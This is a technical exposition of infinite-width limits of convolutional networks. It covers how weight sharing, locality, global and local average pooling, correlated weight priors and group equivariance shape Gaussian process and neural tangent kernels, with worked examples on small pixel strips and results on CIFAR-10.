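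*Synergy and Symmetry in Deep Learning* (Xiao and Pennington, 2022) gives a result that makes the equality less surprising. A locally connected network with $n$ channels can represent every function that a flattened convolutional network with $n$ channels can. But a convolutional network with $dn$ channels, where $d$ is the number of positions, can represent every function that the locally connected network can. Extra channels can therefore make up for the restriction that weight sharing places on a network of fixed size.

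With one hidden layer, networks with and without weight sharing have the same output covariance for any number of channels, because the readout weights alone remove the cross-position terms. Sharing then affects only higher moments. A shared filter with large weights produces large activations at every position, so the typical size of the output varies more between random networks than it does with separate filters. This variation disappears as the number of channels grows.

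Some kinds of weight sharing still have an effect in the limit. Yang (2019), in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing*, considers networks that reuse one weight matrix at successive steps. A simple recurrent network that takes input only at the first step and gives output only at the last has the same limit as a network with a new matrix at each step. The limit changes for a residual network because the skip connections carry earlier products of the matrix forward, where they correlate with later ones, and the activations grow much faster than they would with separate matrices.

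### The same result for gradient descent

The neural tangent kernel sums products of derivatives over all parameters, so sharing might be expected to matter more there. A shared weight affects the output through every position at which the filter is applied:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \omega_{ij,\beta}} = \sum_a \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_{i,a}}\; y_{j,a+\beta}.$$

Multiplying this derivative for $x$ by the same derivative for $x'$ gives a double sum over positions $a$ and $a'$. In a locally connected network, each position has its own weight, so the sum contains only the terms with $a=a'$.

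Yang shows that the extra terms vanish in the limit. Let $\Pi_{a,a'}$ be the sum over channels of the gradient at position $a$ on $x$ times the gradient at position $a'$ on $x'$. At the top of a flattened network, the gradient with respect to an activation is just the readout weight for that channel and position. Readout weights at different positions are independent with mean zero, so $\Pi_{a,a'}=0$ for $a\neq a'$. Going back through a convolution, each new entry is a weighted sum of old entries with the same displacement $a'-a$, so an entry that starts at zero stays at zero in every layer. (In the printed formula for the weights' contribution, $\phi$ and $\phi'$ appear to have changed places.)

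The remaining terms are those of the locally connected network. Infinitely wide networks that flatten and are trained by gradient descent on squared error therefore make the same predictions with and without weight sharing. *Tensor Programs II* (2020) treats flattening together with global average pooling, whose gradient recursions differ only in their starting condition.

### What locality contributes

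The flattened kernel still differs from the fully connected one, because each unit receives only a small patch of the image. With one hidden layer the difference is easy to write down. Let $x_{[a]}$ be the patch around position $a$, and let $\kappa$ be the one-hidden-layer fully connected kernel without its output bias, applied to patches. Then

$$k_{\text{flat}}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac1d\sum_a \kappa\bigl(x_{[a]},x'_{[a]}\bigr).$$

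Adding kernels corresponds to adding independent Gaussian processes, so a random function from this prior has the form

$$f(x) = b + \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_a g_a\bigl(x_{[a]}\bigr),$$

where the $g_a$ are independent draws from the process with kernel $\kappa$. *A Gaussian Process perspective on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) also finds that convolution leads naturally to an additive kernel. For tangent kernels, *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios* (2021) relates one-hidden-layer convolutional and locally connected networks to a fully connected kernel on patches.

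Shared filters compute the same features at every position, but the dense output layer combines those features with new, independent random weights at each position. With infinitely many features, the resulting functions $g$ at different positions are independent.

The additive form rules out interactions between pixels that never appear in the same patch. On the six-pixel strip with filters of size three, the first and fourth pixels are such a pair. Hold the other pixels fixed and write $f(s,t)$ for the output when the first pixel has value $s$ and the fourth has value $t$. Every function in the prior satisfies

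$$f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) - f(0,0).$$

If the process outputs 0 when both pixels are dark and 1 when either is lit alone, it must output 2 when both are lit, so it cannot learn the rule "exactly one of these two pixels is lit" from any amount of data. A fully connected ReLU kernel doesn't have this restriction because each hidden unit combines all the pixels before the nonlinearity.

Adding layers relaxes this restriction. With $L$ convolutional layers, the prior is still a sum of independent functions, one per position, but each function depends on a region of $2L+1$ pixels, and the pixels within a region can interact. Two layers are enough for the first and fourth pixels of the strip to interact. On a 32 × 32 image with 3 × 3 filters and zero padding, the network needs 16 layers before any region contains two opposite corners. In a small CIFAR-10 comparison, Novak and colleagues found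 that flattened kernels generally beat fully connected ones, and they attributed this to local connectivity. They also noted that shallow convolutional kernels can miss nonlinear interactions between distant pixels.

### Shifting both images, or only one

If each image is written as a single long vector of pixel values, applying the same rotation to both vectors leaves a fully connected kernel unchanged. Such rotations include every reordering of the pixels. The flattened kernel does not have this symmetry, because it depends on the dot product of the two images' colour values at each position separately. It does stay the same if the colour vectors are rotated differently at each pixel, as long as the rotation at a given pixel is the same for both images.

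Xiao and Pennington use the size of these symmetry groups to measure how much image structure a method ignores. For 32 × 32 colour images, rotations of the whole pixel space have 4,717,056 free parameters, while rotating each pixel's colours separately has 3,072. A flattened convolutional network with finitely many channels is guaranteed to be symmetric only under a single colour rotation applied to every pixel, which has 3 free parameters. A locally connected network is guaranteed to be symmetric under the separate rotations at any width. Weight sharing therefore reduces the symmetry of a finite network, but this reduction disappears in the infinite-channel limit.

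With circular padding, shifting both images by the same amount also leaves the flattened kernel unchanged. The shift moves every equal-position entry to a new position, so the average over positions doesn't change. The fully connected kernel has this symmetry too, because a circular shift only reorders the pixels.

| Change to the images | Fully connected kernel | Flattened kernel, circular padding |
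|---|---|---|
| Same rotation of pixel space for both | Unchanged | Generally changes |
| Separate colour rotation at each pixel, same for both | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Same shift for both | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Shift of one image only | Generally changes | Generally changes |

In the four-pixel example, shifting both copies of $x$ leaves $k_{\text{flat}}(x,x)$ at 0.5, while shifting only one reduces it to 0.106. Xiao and Pennington call the symmetry under joint shifts algorithmic invariance, and distinguish it from functional invariance, which requires $f$ to take the same value on an image and its shifted copy. Under algorithmic invariance, shifting all the training and test images together doesn't affect the predictions, but training on centred objects and testing on shifted ones does.

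Joint symmetry also doesn't require shared weights. A single locally connected network applies a different filter at each position, but all the filters are drawn from the same distribution, so positions don't differ when averaged over networks.

A convolutional network's hidden layers have the stronger property of equivariance, which the array $Q$ reflects. In the four-pixel example, equivariance produces the entries of $\tfrac13$ at $(1,2)$, $(2,3)$ and $(4,1)$, which are as large as the variance terms for a single image. All three lie off the diagonal, so the flattened kernel omits them. The outputs on $x$ and $x'$ are then related only to the extent that the two maps are similar at the same position, as they would be without equivariance. Novak and colleagues conclude that, without pooling, equivariance is "guaranteed to play no role" in Bayesian inference with infinitely many channels.

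### Pooling without weight sharing

Novak and colleagues make a further claim, that a locally connected network with global average pooling also has the flattened convolutional kernel, up to scale. The pooled formula sums $Q^L_{a,a'}$ over all pairs of positions. If the terms with $a\neq a'$ were zero, only the equal-position sum would remain, divided by $d^2$ instead of $d$, and the kernel would be

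$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{k_{\text{flat}}(x,x')-\sigma_b^2}{d}.$$

Whether those terms are zero depends on the nonlinearity. Separate filters and biases make the values at two positions independent before the nonlinearity. The values after it are independent too, so the average of their product is the product of their averages:

$$Q^L_{a,a'}(x,x') = E[\phi(u)]\,E[\phi(v)] \qquad (a\neq a').$$

For an odd nonlinearity such as the error function or the hyperbolic tangent, both averages are zero and the claim holds exactly. A ReLU output is never negative, and its average is $\sqrt{K/2\pi}$ when its input has variance $K$, so the terms for different positions are positive and the claim fails. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about activations with nonzero mean, whose second moments include a product of means even when the covariance is zero.

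In the four-pixel example, three positions are active for each image, and each active variance is $\tfrac23$. The product of two means is therefore $1/(3\pi)\approx 0.106$, the number called $c$ in the earlier calculation. For $x$ with $x'$, all nine pairs of active positions contribute $c$. For $x$ with itself, the three equal-position terms contribute $\tfrac13$ each and the other six contribute $c$. The similarity is

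$$\frac{9c}{1+6c} = \frac{3}{\pi+2} \approx 0.58,$$

compared with 0.21 for the flattened kernel and 1 for the pooled convolutional kernel. The increase from 0.21 to 0.58 does not mean that the network recognises shifts. On a six-pixel strip, the pooled locally connected kernel gives 0.58 for any two different lit pixels, whether they are one place apart or three.

The paper's experiments mostly test the case where the claim is exact. Kernels estimated from random pooled locally connected networks, with three hidden layers and the error function as the nonlinearity, converged to the rescaled flattened kernel on images reduced to 8 × 8 pixels. When comparing against trained networks of the same kind, Novak and colleagues used the rescaled flattened kernel instead of computing a separate pooled one.

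They also report that eight-layer locally connected ReLU networks performed "nearly identically" with and without pooling on the full CIFAR-10 data, as did the corresponding Gaussian processes. The appendix does not specify how they obtained the pooled Gaussian process. If they rescaled the flattened kernel again, the two Gaussian processes would agree automatically, and their agreement would not be evidence for the approximation.

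Similar accuracy would still be plausible with the correct ReLU kernel, even though its values can be far from those of the rescaled flattened kernel. If the variance before the last nonlinearity were the same number $q$ at every position in every image, the terms for different positions would add the same constant, $\sigma_w^2 q(1-1/d)/2\pi$, to every entry of the kernel. This has the same effect as a larger output bias, which shifts the outputs for all images together and so helps little in telling them apart. Eight unpadded 3 × 3 layers reduce a 32 × 32 image to a 16 × 16 map in which each position covers a 17 × 17 region, and averaging over regions of that size should make the variances more even. With equal variances and $d=256$, the constant would make up about 99 percent of the kernel value of an image with itself, excluding the output bias.

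## How do pooling and correlated weights bring translation into the covariance?

Global average pooling brings translation into the kernel because it keeps the entries of $Q^L$ that compare different positions. The filters must be shared for these entries to carry information about patterns that have moved. A pattern at position $a$ in one image and at $a'$ in the other then produces a large entry at that pair of positions.

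### The pooled kernel as an average over shifts

Let $T_s x$ be the input $x$ moved $s$ places to the right, with the pixels that leave at one end re-entering at the other. Convolution with circular padding is equivariant, so the feature map of $T_s x'$ at position $a$ has the same value as the map of $x'$ at position $a-s$. It follows that

$$Q^L_{a,a}(x,T_s x') = Q^L_{a,a-s}(x,x').$$

The left-hand side compares the same position in both inputs, which is all that the flattened kernel needs. The right-hand side compares positions $s$ places apart in the original inputs. Averaging the flattened kernel over all $d$ shifts therefore includes every pair of positions exactly once:

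$$\frac1d\sum_{s} k_{\text{flat}}(x,T_s x') = \sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{d^2}\sum_{s}\sum_a Q^L_{a,a-s}(x,x') = k_{\text{pool}}(x,x').$$

Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, state this identity for both the Gaussian process kernel and the tangent kernel. (Their version has an extra factor of one over the number of positions, because their flattened kernel is a sum over positions instead of an average.)

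In the four-pixel example, the flattened kernel is 0.5 for $x$ with itself and 0.106 for $x$ with each of its three shifted copies. These four values average to $(0.5+3\times0.106)/4 = 0.205$, the pooled value from the worked example. The flattened tangent kernel is 1 for $x$ with itself and again 0.106 for $x$ with each shifted copy. These average to 0.330, the pooled tangent kernel.

The identity also describes the functions in the prior. Draw a function $h$ from the flattened process and average it over all shifts of its input:

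$$f(x)=\frac1d\sum_s h(T_s x).$$

The result is a draw from the pooled process. Averaging removes the part of $h$ that changes when the input shifts, so the variance at $x$ falls from 0.5 to 0.205.

With one hidden layer, the pooled prior has another simple form. In place of the flattened prior's independent functions $g_a$, a single random function $g$ scores every patch:

$$f(x)=b+\frac1d\sum_a g\bigl(x_{[a]}\bigr).$$

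Such a function depends on which patches an image contains but ignores their arrangement. On a ring of eight pixels with filters of size three, two lit pixels three places apart produce the same collection of patches as two lit pixels four places apart, so every function in the prior gives both images the same value. Deeper networks compare larger patches, which contain more of the arrangement.

### Training on every shifted copy

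Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as shifted or mirrored ones, with the same labels. Li and colleagues prove that, with circular padding, noise-free regression with the pooled kernel makes the same predictions as regression with the flattened kernel does when the training set is augmented with every shift of every image.

Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of kernel values, one weight per training image. Let $\alpha_i$ be the weights that fit the original targets under the pooled kernel. In the flattened regression, suppose each of the $d$ shifted copies of image $i$ has weight $\alpha_i/d$. Summing over the copies averages the flattened kernel over shifts and gives $\alpha_i k_{\text{pool}}$, so the two regressions make the same prediction at every input. These weights also fit the shifted copies, because the pooled kernel takes the same value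 for every shift of an input. If the flattened regression's kernel matrix is invertible, these are the only weights that fit.

Suppose again that the function equals 1 at the four-pixel input $x$. The pooled regression gives $x$ a weight of $1/0.205\approx4.89$. The flattened regression on all four copies gives each one a quarter of that, about 1.22.

The pooled kernel makes full augmentation computationally feasible. Explicit augmentation with 1,024 shifts of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would require regression on 51.2 million images. An exact solution would take about a billion times as long, because the time grows with the cube of the number of images. Pooling keeps the matrix at its original size, though each entry takes more computation.

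An infinitely wide locally connected network has the same flattened kernel as a convolutional network, even though it doesn't share weights. If its training data is augmented with every shifted copy, it makes the same mean predictions as a pooled convolutional network trained on the original data.

Only the mean predictions match. Every function drawn from the pooled posterior is invariant to shifts, but a function drawn from the augmented posterior generally still changes when a new image is shifted. The augmented regression also treats the $d$ copies of an image as $d$ independent measurements of its label, so the pooled regression must use a noise variance $d$ times smaller to get the same mean. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) cite an argument by van der Wilk and colleagues (2018) that Bayesian inference should not count altered copies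 as extra data, and that the invariance belongs in the prior, which is where pooling puts it.

Li and colleagues' proof holds for any finite group of transformations, not only shifts, provided that applying the same transformation to both inputs leaves the original kernel unchanged. A group is a set that contains the inverse of each member and the combination of any two. In the smallest example, mirroring, averaging $k(x,x')$ with the kernel of $x$ and the mirrored $x'$ has the same effect as doubling the training set with mirrored images, but the kernel matrix stays the same size.

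### Zero padding and local average pooling

The shift-averaging identity is exact only with circular padding. With zero padding and no biases, a pattern on a background of zeros can move without changing the pooled output if the activity it causes stays away from the border. In the four-pixel example, that activity reaches the border, so the invariance is approximate. Photographs rarely have a background of zeros, and a real shift also brings new content into the frame. Novak and colleagues therefore describe the pooled predictions as translation invariant "modulo edge effects".

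These edge effects reach further in deeper networks. With 14 layers of 3 × 3 filters on a 32 × 32 image, the padding affects every position of the last map except the central 4 × 4, although its influence weakens towards the middle.

Circular shifts have a different drawback. They can put the bow of a ship at one edge of the picture and its stern at the other, and Li and colleagues argue that training on such images can harm accuracy. They therefore introduced local average pooling, which allows shifts of at most $c$ places. In one dimension with circular padding, its kernel is

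$$k_c(x,x') = \frac{1}{(2c+1)^2}\sum_{\Delta=-c}^{c}\;\sum_{\Delta'=-c}^{c} k_{\text{flat}}(T_{\Delta}x,\,T_{\Delta'}x').$$

Only the difference $\delta=\Delta'-\Delta$ matters, because shifting both inputs together leaves the flattened kernel unchanged. There are $2c+1-|\delta|$ ways to obtain a given difference, so

$$k_c(x,x')=\sum_{\delta=-2c}^{2c}\frac{2c+1-|\delta|}{(2c+1)^2}\;k_{\text{flat}}(x,T_\delta x').$$

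This is again an average of the flattened kernel over shifts, but with weights that decrease linearly with distance. Setting $c=0$ gives the flattened kernel. With zero padding, setting $c$ to the image width gives the pooled kernel.

An ordinary network layer has the same effect if, before flattening, it replaces each value in the last maps with the mean over the surrounding window, which is $2c+1$ positions wide. Li and colleagues call this a box blur layer and prove the equivalence. Like other average pooling, the blur turns $Q$ into $BQB^\top$ for a fixed matrix $B$. The flattened readout then sums the diagonal of $BQB^\top$, which gives the same entries of $Q$ the same weights as local average pooling.

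Li and colleagues also tried the blur in trained ten-layer networks whose final dense layer kept its random starting values, and pooling still improved accuracy. This counts against an older explanation that pooling helps by reducing the number of weights to train in the last layer, since that layer had no trained weights here.

Local average pooling is not exactly the same as training on slightly shifted copies. Two shifts of $c$ places combine into one of $2c$, so the allowed shifts do not form a group and the equivalence theorem doesn't apply.

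### Correlated weights in place of pooling

Pooling restores spatial correlation to the kernel by changing the architecture. Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk show in *Correlated Weights in Infinite Limits of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) that changing the prior on the weights can do the same. They attribute the loss of spatial correlation in the flattened kernel to the usual assumption that all weights are independent, rather than to the infinite width.

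Let $A_{j,p}(x)$ be the activation of channel $j$ at position $p$ in the last of $n$ feature maps. The output, leaving out the bias, is

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_p W_{j,p}\,A_{j,p}(x).$$

Weights from different channels remain independent with mean zero. Within a channel, the weights at positions $p$ and $p'$ now have covariance $S[p,p']/n$. In the covariance of $f(x)$ and $f(x')$, the products of weights from different channels average to zero, which leaves

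$$E[f(x)f(x')]=\sum_{p,p'}S[p,p']\;\frac1n\sum_{j}E\bigl[A_{j,p}(x)A_{j,p'}(x')\bigr].$$

The average over channels converges to the array called $Q^L$ above, which Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk write as $V$. The kernel is therefore

$$K(x,x')=\sum_{p,p'}S[p,p']\,V[p,p'](x,x').$$

The central limit theorem still applies, because it needs independence only between channels.

If $S$ is diagonal with entries $\sigma_w^2/d$, the formula gives the flattened kernel. If every entry equals $\sigma_w^2/d^2$, all the weights in a channel are identical and the result is the pooled kernel. Between these extremes, Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk propose

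$$S[p,p']\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{distance}(p,p')}{l}\right),$$

which approaches the diagonal case as the lengthscale $l$ goes to zero and the constant case as $l$ goes to infinity. Local average pooling belongs to the same family. Its $S$ is proportional to $B^\top B$, whose entries fall off linearly with distance.

With one hidden layer, $S$ controls how the function that scores a patch varies across the image. With an exponential $S$, neighbouring positions have similar functions and distant positions have nearly independent ones.

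The table compares these choices on a ring of six pixels, with one convolutional layer of size-three filters and a ReLU. Each entry is the normalised similarity of two strips, each with one lit pixel.

| Kernel | One place apart | Two places | Three places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| Flattened (diagonal $S$) | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0 |
| Exponential $S$, $l=1$ | 0.551 | 0.291 | 0.156 |
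| Local average pooling, $c=1$ | 0.754 | 0.455 | 0.209 |
| Exponential $S$, $l=3$ | 0.816 | 0.640 | 0.522 |
| Pooled (constant $S$) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the intermediate kernels, a small shift changes the prediction only a little. If we observe the value 1 at one strip, the exponential kernel with $l=3$ predicts 0.816 for a shift of one place and 0.522 for a shift of three, so distant shifts can still have different labels.

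Correlated weights also work inside the network. If the weights within a filter have covariance $S$, the convolution step becomes

$$K_{q,q'}(x,x')=\sum_{p,p'}S[p,p']\,V_{q+p,\,q'+p'}(x,x'),$$

where $p$ and $p'$ run over the places in the filter. With independent weights, only the terms with $p=p'$ remain, as in the usual convolution step. With correlated weights, even a flattened network needs covariances between different positions in its earlier layers, so it no longer has the same kernel as a locally connected network. Each entry then requires a sum over 81 pairs for a 3 × 3 filter instead of nine terms.

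### Experiments on CIFAR-10

Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk tested the last-layer version on CIFAR-10 subsets of 40 to 10,240 images, with equal numbers from each class. One architecture had 14 convolutional layers and ended in a 32 × 32 map. The other, the ten-layer Myrtle network, pools between layers and ends in an 8 × 8 map. In place of the plain exponential, they used the Matérn-3/2 function, which is flatter at short distances:

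$$S[p,p']=\left(1+\frac{\sqrt3\,r}{\lambda}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt3\,r}{\lambda}\right),\qquad r=\text{distance}(p,p').$$

For each lengthscale $\lambda$, they measured accuracy by four-fold cross-validation, which trains on three quarters of the subset and tests on the remaining quarter, repeating until each quarter has been the test set once. They took the best result over a range of noise variances.

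An intermediate lengthscale beat both independent weights and full pooling. The gain over pooling was modest but consistent, particularly for the 14-layer network, and it grew with subset size. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the noise variance and the best lengthscale were chosen on the same folds used to report the results. The largest subset was run only once.

The best lengthscale was about 17 for both architectures. At this value the correlation between two weights is 0.995 for neighbouring positions, 0.48 at a distance of 17 and 0.06 between opposite corners of a 32 × 32 map. Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk speculate that the shared value reflects a property of the CIFAR-10 images. That is doubtful if distances are measured in positions on the last map, as their formula suggests. Each position in the 8 × 8 map corresponds to a 4 × 4 block of pixels, so a lengthscale of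 17 would be 68 pixels in that network but 17 pixels in the network with the 32 × 32 map. On the 8 × 8 map even the weights at opposite corners have a correlation of 0.73, so the result is close to full pooling.

The result for the 14-layer network does agree with local average pooling. Li and colleagues obtained their best CIFAR-10 accuracies with $c$ equal to 12 or 16. Away from the borders, the corresponding weights fall to half their maximum at shifts of 12.5 and 16.5 pixels along one axis, close to the distance at which the Matérn correlation falls to half its maximum. Both searches therefore led to kernels that tolerate shifts of a large part of the image's width but still take some account of position.

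In a second experiment, Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk replaced the pooling between layers of the Myrtle network. Averaging over 2 × 2 blocks and then applying a 3 × 3 filter is equivalent to using a 6 × 6 filter whose weights are equal within each block. They instead used 6 × 6 filters with smoothly correlated weights, and tested them on subsets of up to 1,280 images. Independent weights did clearly worse than the original network. A small amount of correlation recovered its accuracy, but no lengthscale improved on it. They still see a practical advantage, because gradient methods can tune a lengthscale, while choosing whether to pool requires a separate trial for each option.

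### Patch-based convolutional Gaussian processes

In 2017, van der Wilk and colleagues built a convolutional Gaussian process without starting from a neural network. They placed a Gaussian process prior directly on a function $g$ that scores a patch, and summed its values over all patches. This gives the one-hidden-layer pooled form above, but with any choice of kernel for the patches. Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk point out that the same model arises as the limit of a one-layer network with Gaussian-shaped activations.

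Full invariance proved too restrictive for this shallow model, so van der Wilk and colleagues multiplied the score at each position $p$ by a constant $\alpha_p$, which gives $S[p,p']=\alpha_p\alpha_{p'}$. Every position still has the same function $g$, scaled by its constant, and they learned the constants by maximising the probability of the training data.

Dutordoir and colleagues (2020) instead let the correlation between positions decay with distance, and named the resulting property "translation insensitivity". Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk note that this is the same kernel as their one-layer construction, and that it improved performance while adding few parameters to learn. The two lines of work add depth differently. A deep network with correlated weights still has a Gaussian process as its limit, but Novak and colleagues observe that stacking patch-based processes, with the output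 of each becoming the input of the next, produces a model that is no longer a Gaussian process.

### Correlated filters in trained networks

Fortuin and colleagues looked for spatial correlation in the weights of networks trained by gradient descent. In a small network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, neighbouring weights in the 3 × 3 filters had strong positive correlations. Weights further apart had negative correlations in the first layer and little correlation in the second. A 20-layer residual network trained ten times on CIFAR-10 had spatially correlated weights in every layer, with stronger correlations in later layers.

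They then used a correlated prior for approximate Bayesian inference in networks of ordinary width. The covariance between two weights in a filter was proportional to $\exp(-\text{distance}/\lambda)$ with $\lambda=1$, so horizontal and vertical neighbours had a correlation of 0.37. The correlated prior generally improved classification compared with independent weights, but with the standard posterior the improvement was small for the digit and clothing images and for CIFAR-10. It was larger for the CIFAR-10 network when they artificially sharpened the posterior, which departs from Bayes' rule.

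These findings give some support to correlated priors inside the network. They provide less evidence about the last layer, where the infinite-width experiments showed the clearest gains, because Fortuin and colleagues measured correlations within filters three positions wide, not across a whole feature map.

### Rotations and other symmetries

The same construction works for symmetries other than shifts. Misof, Kessel and Gerken (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels*, derive both kernels for group convolutional networks, whose feature maps have one value for each transformation in a group. If the group consists of shifts and quarter turns, each value corresponds to a position and one of four orientations. The covariance array has an entry for each pair of transformations, the convolution step averages entries as before, and group pooling averages over all pairs.

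For quarter turns, the new kernel is an average of ordinary pooled convolutional kernels:

$$k_{\text{rot}}(x,x')=\frac14\sum_{r=0}^{3}k_{\text{pool}}(x,R_r x'),$$

where $R_r$ rotates the image by $r$ quarter turns. The identity requires filters whose shape stays the same under rotation, such as squares.

Misof and colleagues also prove that averaging a fully connected kernel over a group gives the kernel of a group convolutional network whose first-layer filters cover the whole input. In the four-pixel example, the fully connected kernel is 0.5 between $x$ and itself and 0.159 between $x$ and each shifted copy, so the average is 0.244. A pooled convolutional network with filters of size four gives the same value, but one with size-three filters gives 0.205. Augmentation can therefore make a fully connected network as invariant as a pooled convolutional network, but not give it the locality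 of small filters.

They show that when trained by gradient descent on squared error, the augmented and the group convolutional networks have the same mean prediction at every step, up to terms of second order in the learning rate. The mean is over infinitely many random initialisations, and the two kinds of network agree in this mean even on inputs unlike the training data. Individual networks trained on augmented data are mostly not equivariant. In MNIST experiments at ordinary width, the average outputs of the two kinds of network moved closer together as each average included more networks.

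The symmetric tangent kernels predicted more accurately than the ones without the added symmetry. On microscope images of nine types of tissue, a rotation-invariant kernel with five convolutional layers was more accurate than the corresponding ordinary convolutional kernel. By the equivalence above, the ordinary kernel should match it if the training set includes all four rotations of each image, so the comparison measures the value of the symmetry more than that of the architecture. On molecular energies, a kernel invariant to three-dimensional rotations had lower errors than a fully connected one over a range of training set sizes. Complete augmentation is impossible in this case because there are infinitely many rotations.

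## When does the Gaussian limit hold as channels and layers grow?

With a fixed number of layers, a convolutional network approaches its Gaussian process as the number of channels in every hidden layer grows, even if the weights are far from Gaussian. Adding layers instead drives the kernel towards a fixed point at which every pair of inputs looks equally similar.

### From a random covariance to a fixed one

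In a finite network, the array $Q^l$ is an average over finitely many channels, so it differs from one random network to the next. The proof by Novak and colleagues uses the fact, established in deriving the recursion, that given $Q^l$, the feature maps of layer $l$ are exactly Gaussian with covariance $\mathcal{A}(Q^l)$. Without conditioning on $Q^l$, the feature maps follow a mixture of Gaussians with different covariances, which becomes a single Gaussian once the covariance stops varying.

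The characteristic function, which determines a distribution completely, makes this precise. For any vector $t$ of coefficients on the values $z$ in one feature map,

$$E\bigl[e^{i\,t\cdot z}\bigr] = E\Bigl[\exp\bigl(-\tfrac12\, t^\top \mathcal{A}(Q^l)\, t\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The exponential on the right lies between 0 and 1, so if $Q^l$ converges in probability to a fixed array, the expectation converges to the characteristic function of a Gaussian with that array as its covariance.

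The remaining step is to show that $Q^l$ converges. In the first hidden layer, the channels are independent, so the law of large numbers is enough. In the second, the channels all depend on the same random $Q^1$, so they are independent only given $Q^1$. Novak and colleagues therefore also need the expected product $E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]$ to vary smoothly with the covariance of $u$ and $v$, so that a small error in one layer's array causes only a small error in the next. Their theorem assumes Gaussian weights and a nonlinearity whose derivative grows at most exponentially, a condition that ReLU, the error function and the hyperbolic tangent all satisfy.

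### One layer at a time, or all together

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues take the layers to infinite width one at a time, starting with the first and working up to the output. Each step then follows from an ordinary central limit theorem, because the layer below is already an exact Gaussian process. This argument requires few assumptions about the nonlinearity and extends easily to max pooling and dropout, which sets random activations to zero.

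Taking layers to infinite width one at a time doesn't describe any real network. In a network with 500 channels in every layer, for example, no layer is infinitely wide compared with the next. Novak and colleagues prove convergence as the width of the smallest hidden layer goes to infinity, with no restriction on the layers' relative widths. Both limits give the same kernel.

*Tensor Programs I* extends the result to almost any architecture. It treats a network as a program whose instructions either multiply a vector by a random matrix or apply a function to each coordinate. In the limit, two multiplications have correlated outputs only if they use the same matrix, and the covariance is then the average coordinatewise product of their input vectors. A convolution applies the matrix for filter place $\beta$ at every position, so the rule pairs the values at $a+\beta$ and $a'+\beta$, as in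 the convolution step of the kernel recursion.

### Weights that are not Gaussian

*Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights* (Bassetti and De Palma, 2026) drops the assumption of Gaussian weights. The weights must still be independent with mean zero and identically distributed within each layer, but only finitely many of their moments need to be finite. Earlier work on tensor programs by Golikov and Yang (2022) required either finite moments of every order and very smooth nonlinearities, or weights with tails as light as a Gaussian's. The new theorems cover padding, stride, and average and max pooling, but leave out biases for simplicity.

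The theorem's moment condition on the weights depends on the kind of convergence. For the outputs on any finite set of images to converge, a ReLU network needs weights with a finite moment of some order above two, which is slightly stronger than finite variance. If the nonlinearity grows like a power $r>1$, the required order in each layer is $r$ times that in the layer above it. For the whole random function to converge over a bounded closed set of images, the weights need a finite moment of an order higher than the number of input values, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Gaussian and bounded weights satisfy this condition, but many heavy-tailed distributions do not.

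The first layer is an exception because it sums over three colours and a small filter, and these numbers don't grow. The distribution of its feature maps therefore still depends on the shape of the weight distribution, which affects the kernel. In the four-pixel example, suppose each first-layer weight is $+\sqrt{2/3}$ or $-\sqrt{2/3}$ with equal probability, which leaves the variance unchanged. Where the two maps are independent, the expected product of their ReLU outputs is $\tfrac16$ instead of $1/(3\pi)\approx0.106$, and the flattened similarity of the two inputs rises from 0.212 to 0.333. The outputs still converge to a Gaussian process, but its kernel differs from the one the usual formula gives.

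### How many channels are enough?

Bassetti and De Palma don't give a rate of convergence. Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs*, do so for Gaussian weights and nonlinearities of bounded slope. They measure the gap by the Wasserstein distance, which pairs draws from the two distributions as closely as possible and averages the remaining distances. For all the program's vectors together, each divided by the square root of its length, this distance is at most

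$$c\sum_{m}\frac{1}{\sqrt m},$$

where $m$ runs over the hidden widths and $c$ does not depend on them.

The worked examples cover fully connected, recurrent, residual and attention networks, but not convolutional ones. The theorem should still apply to convolutional networks, because a convolutional layer is a sum of matrix products followed by a function of each coordinate, and flattening and pooling fit the same format. The theorem's weakness is that it gives no value for the constant $c$, which depends on the program, and the program has separate instructions for every position of every image. We therefore can't use it to tell whether 100 channels or 100,000 are enough for a given accuracy.

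Results for fully connected networks show how much such constants can matter. In *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026) start from an earlier bound for a network evaluated on a finite set of inputs. For one hidden layer and a polynomial nonlinearity, they show that this bound is at most of the order of the square root of the ratio of the number of inputs to the width. On the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, such a bound becomes informative only when the width is well above 50,000. Measuring the error per input removes the growth with the number of inputs, and they then obtain a rate of one over the square root of the width for the whole function. This last step also requires a polynomial nonlinearity, which excludes ReLU.

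These are all upper bounds, so the true gap can be smaller. For fully connected networks whose limiting kernel matrix is invertible, Trevisan (2023) had already improved the rate to one over the width. Agazzi and colleagues drew 5,000 random networks at each width and measured how quickly the output distribution approached its limit. The distance fell as the width to the power −0.92 for a deep fully connected network, −0.80 for a residual one and −0.58 for a recurrent one. Sampling error affects these exponents, since at this sample size it starts to dominate at widths of about 70.

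### Finite-width corrections and shared filters

The mixture of Gaussians also gives the size of the correction directly. Let $\nu$ be the variance of a network's output given its hidden layers. The fourth moment of the output is $3E[\nu^2]$, so the excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and positive for heavier tails, is

$$\frac{E[f^4]}{E[f^2]^2}-3 = \frac{3\,\mathrm{Var}(\nu)}{E[\nu]^2}.$$

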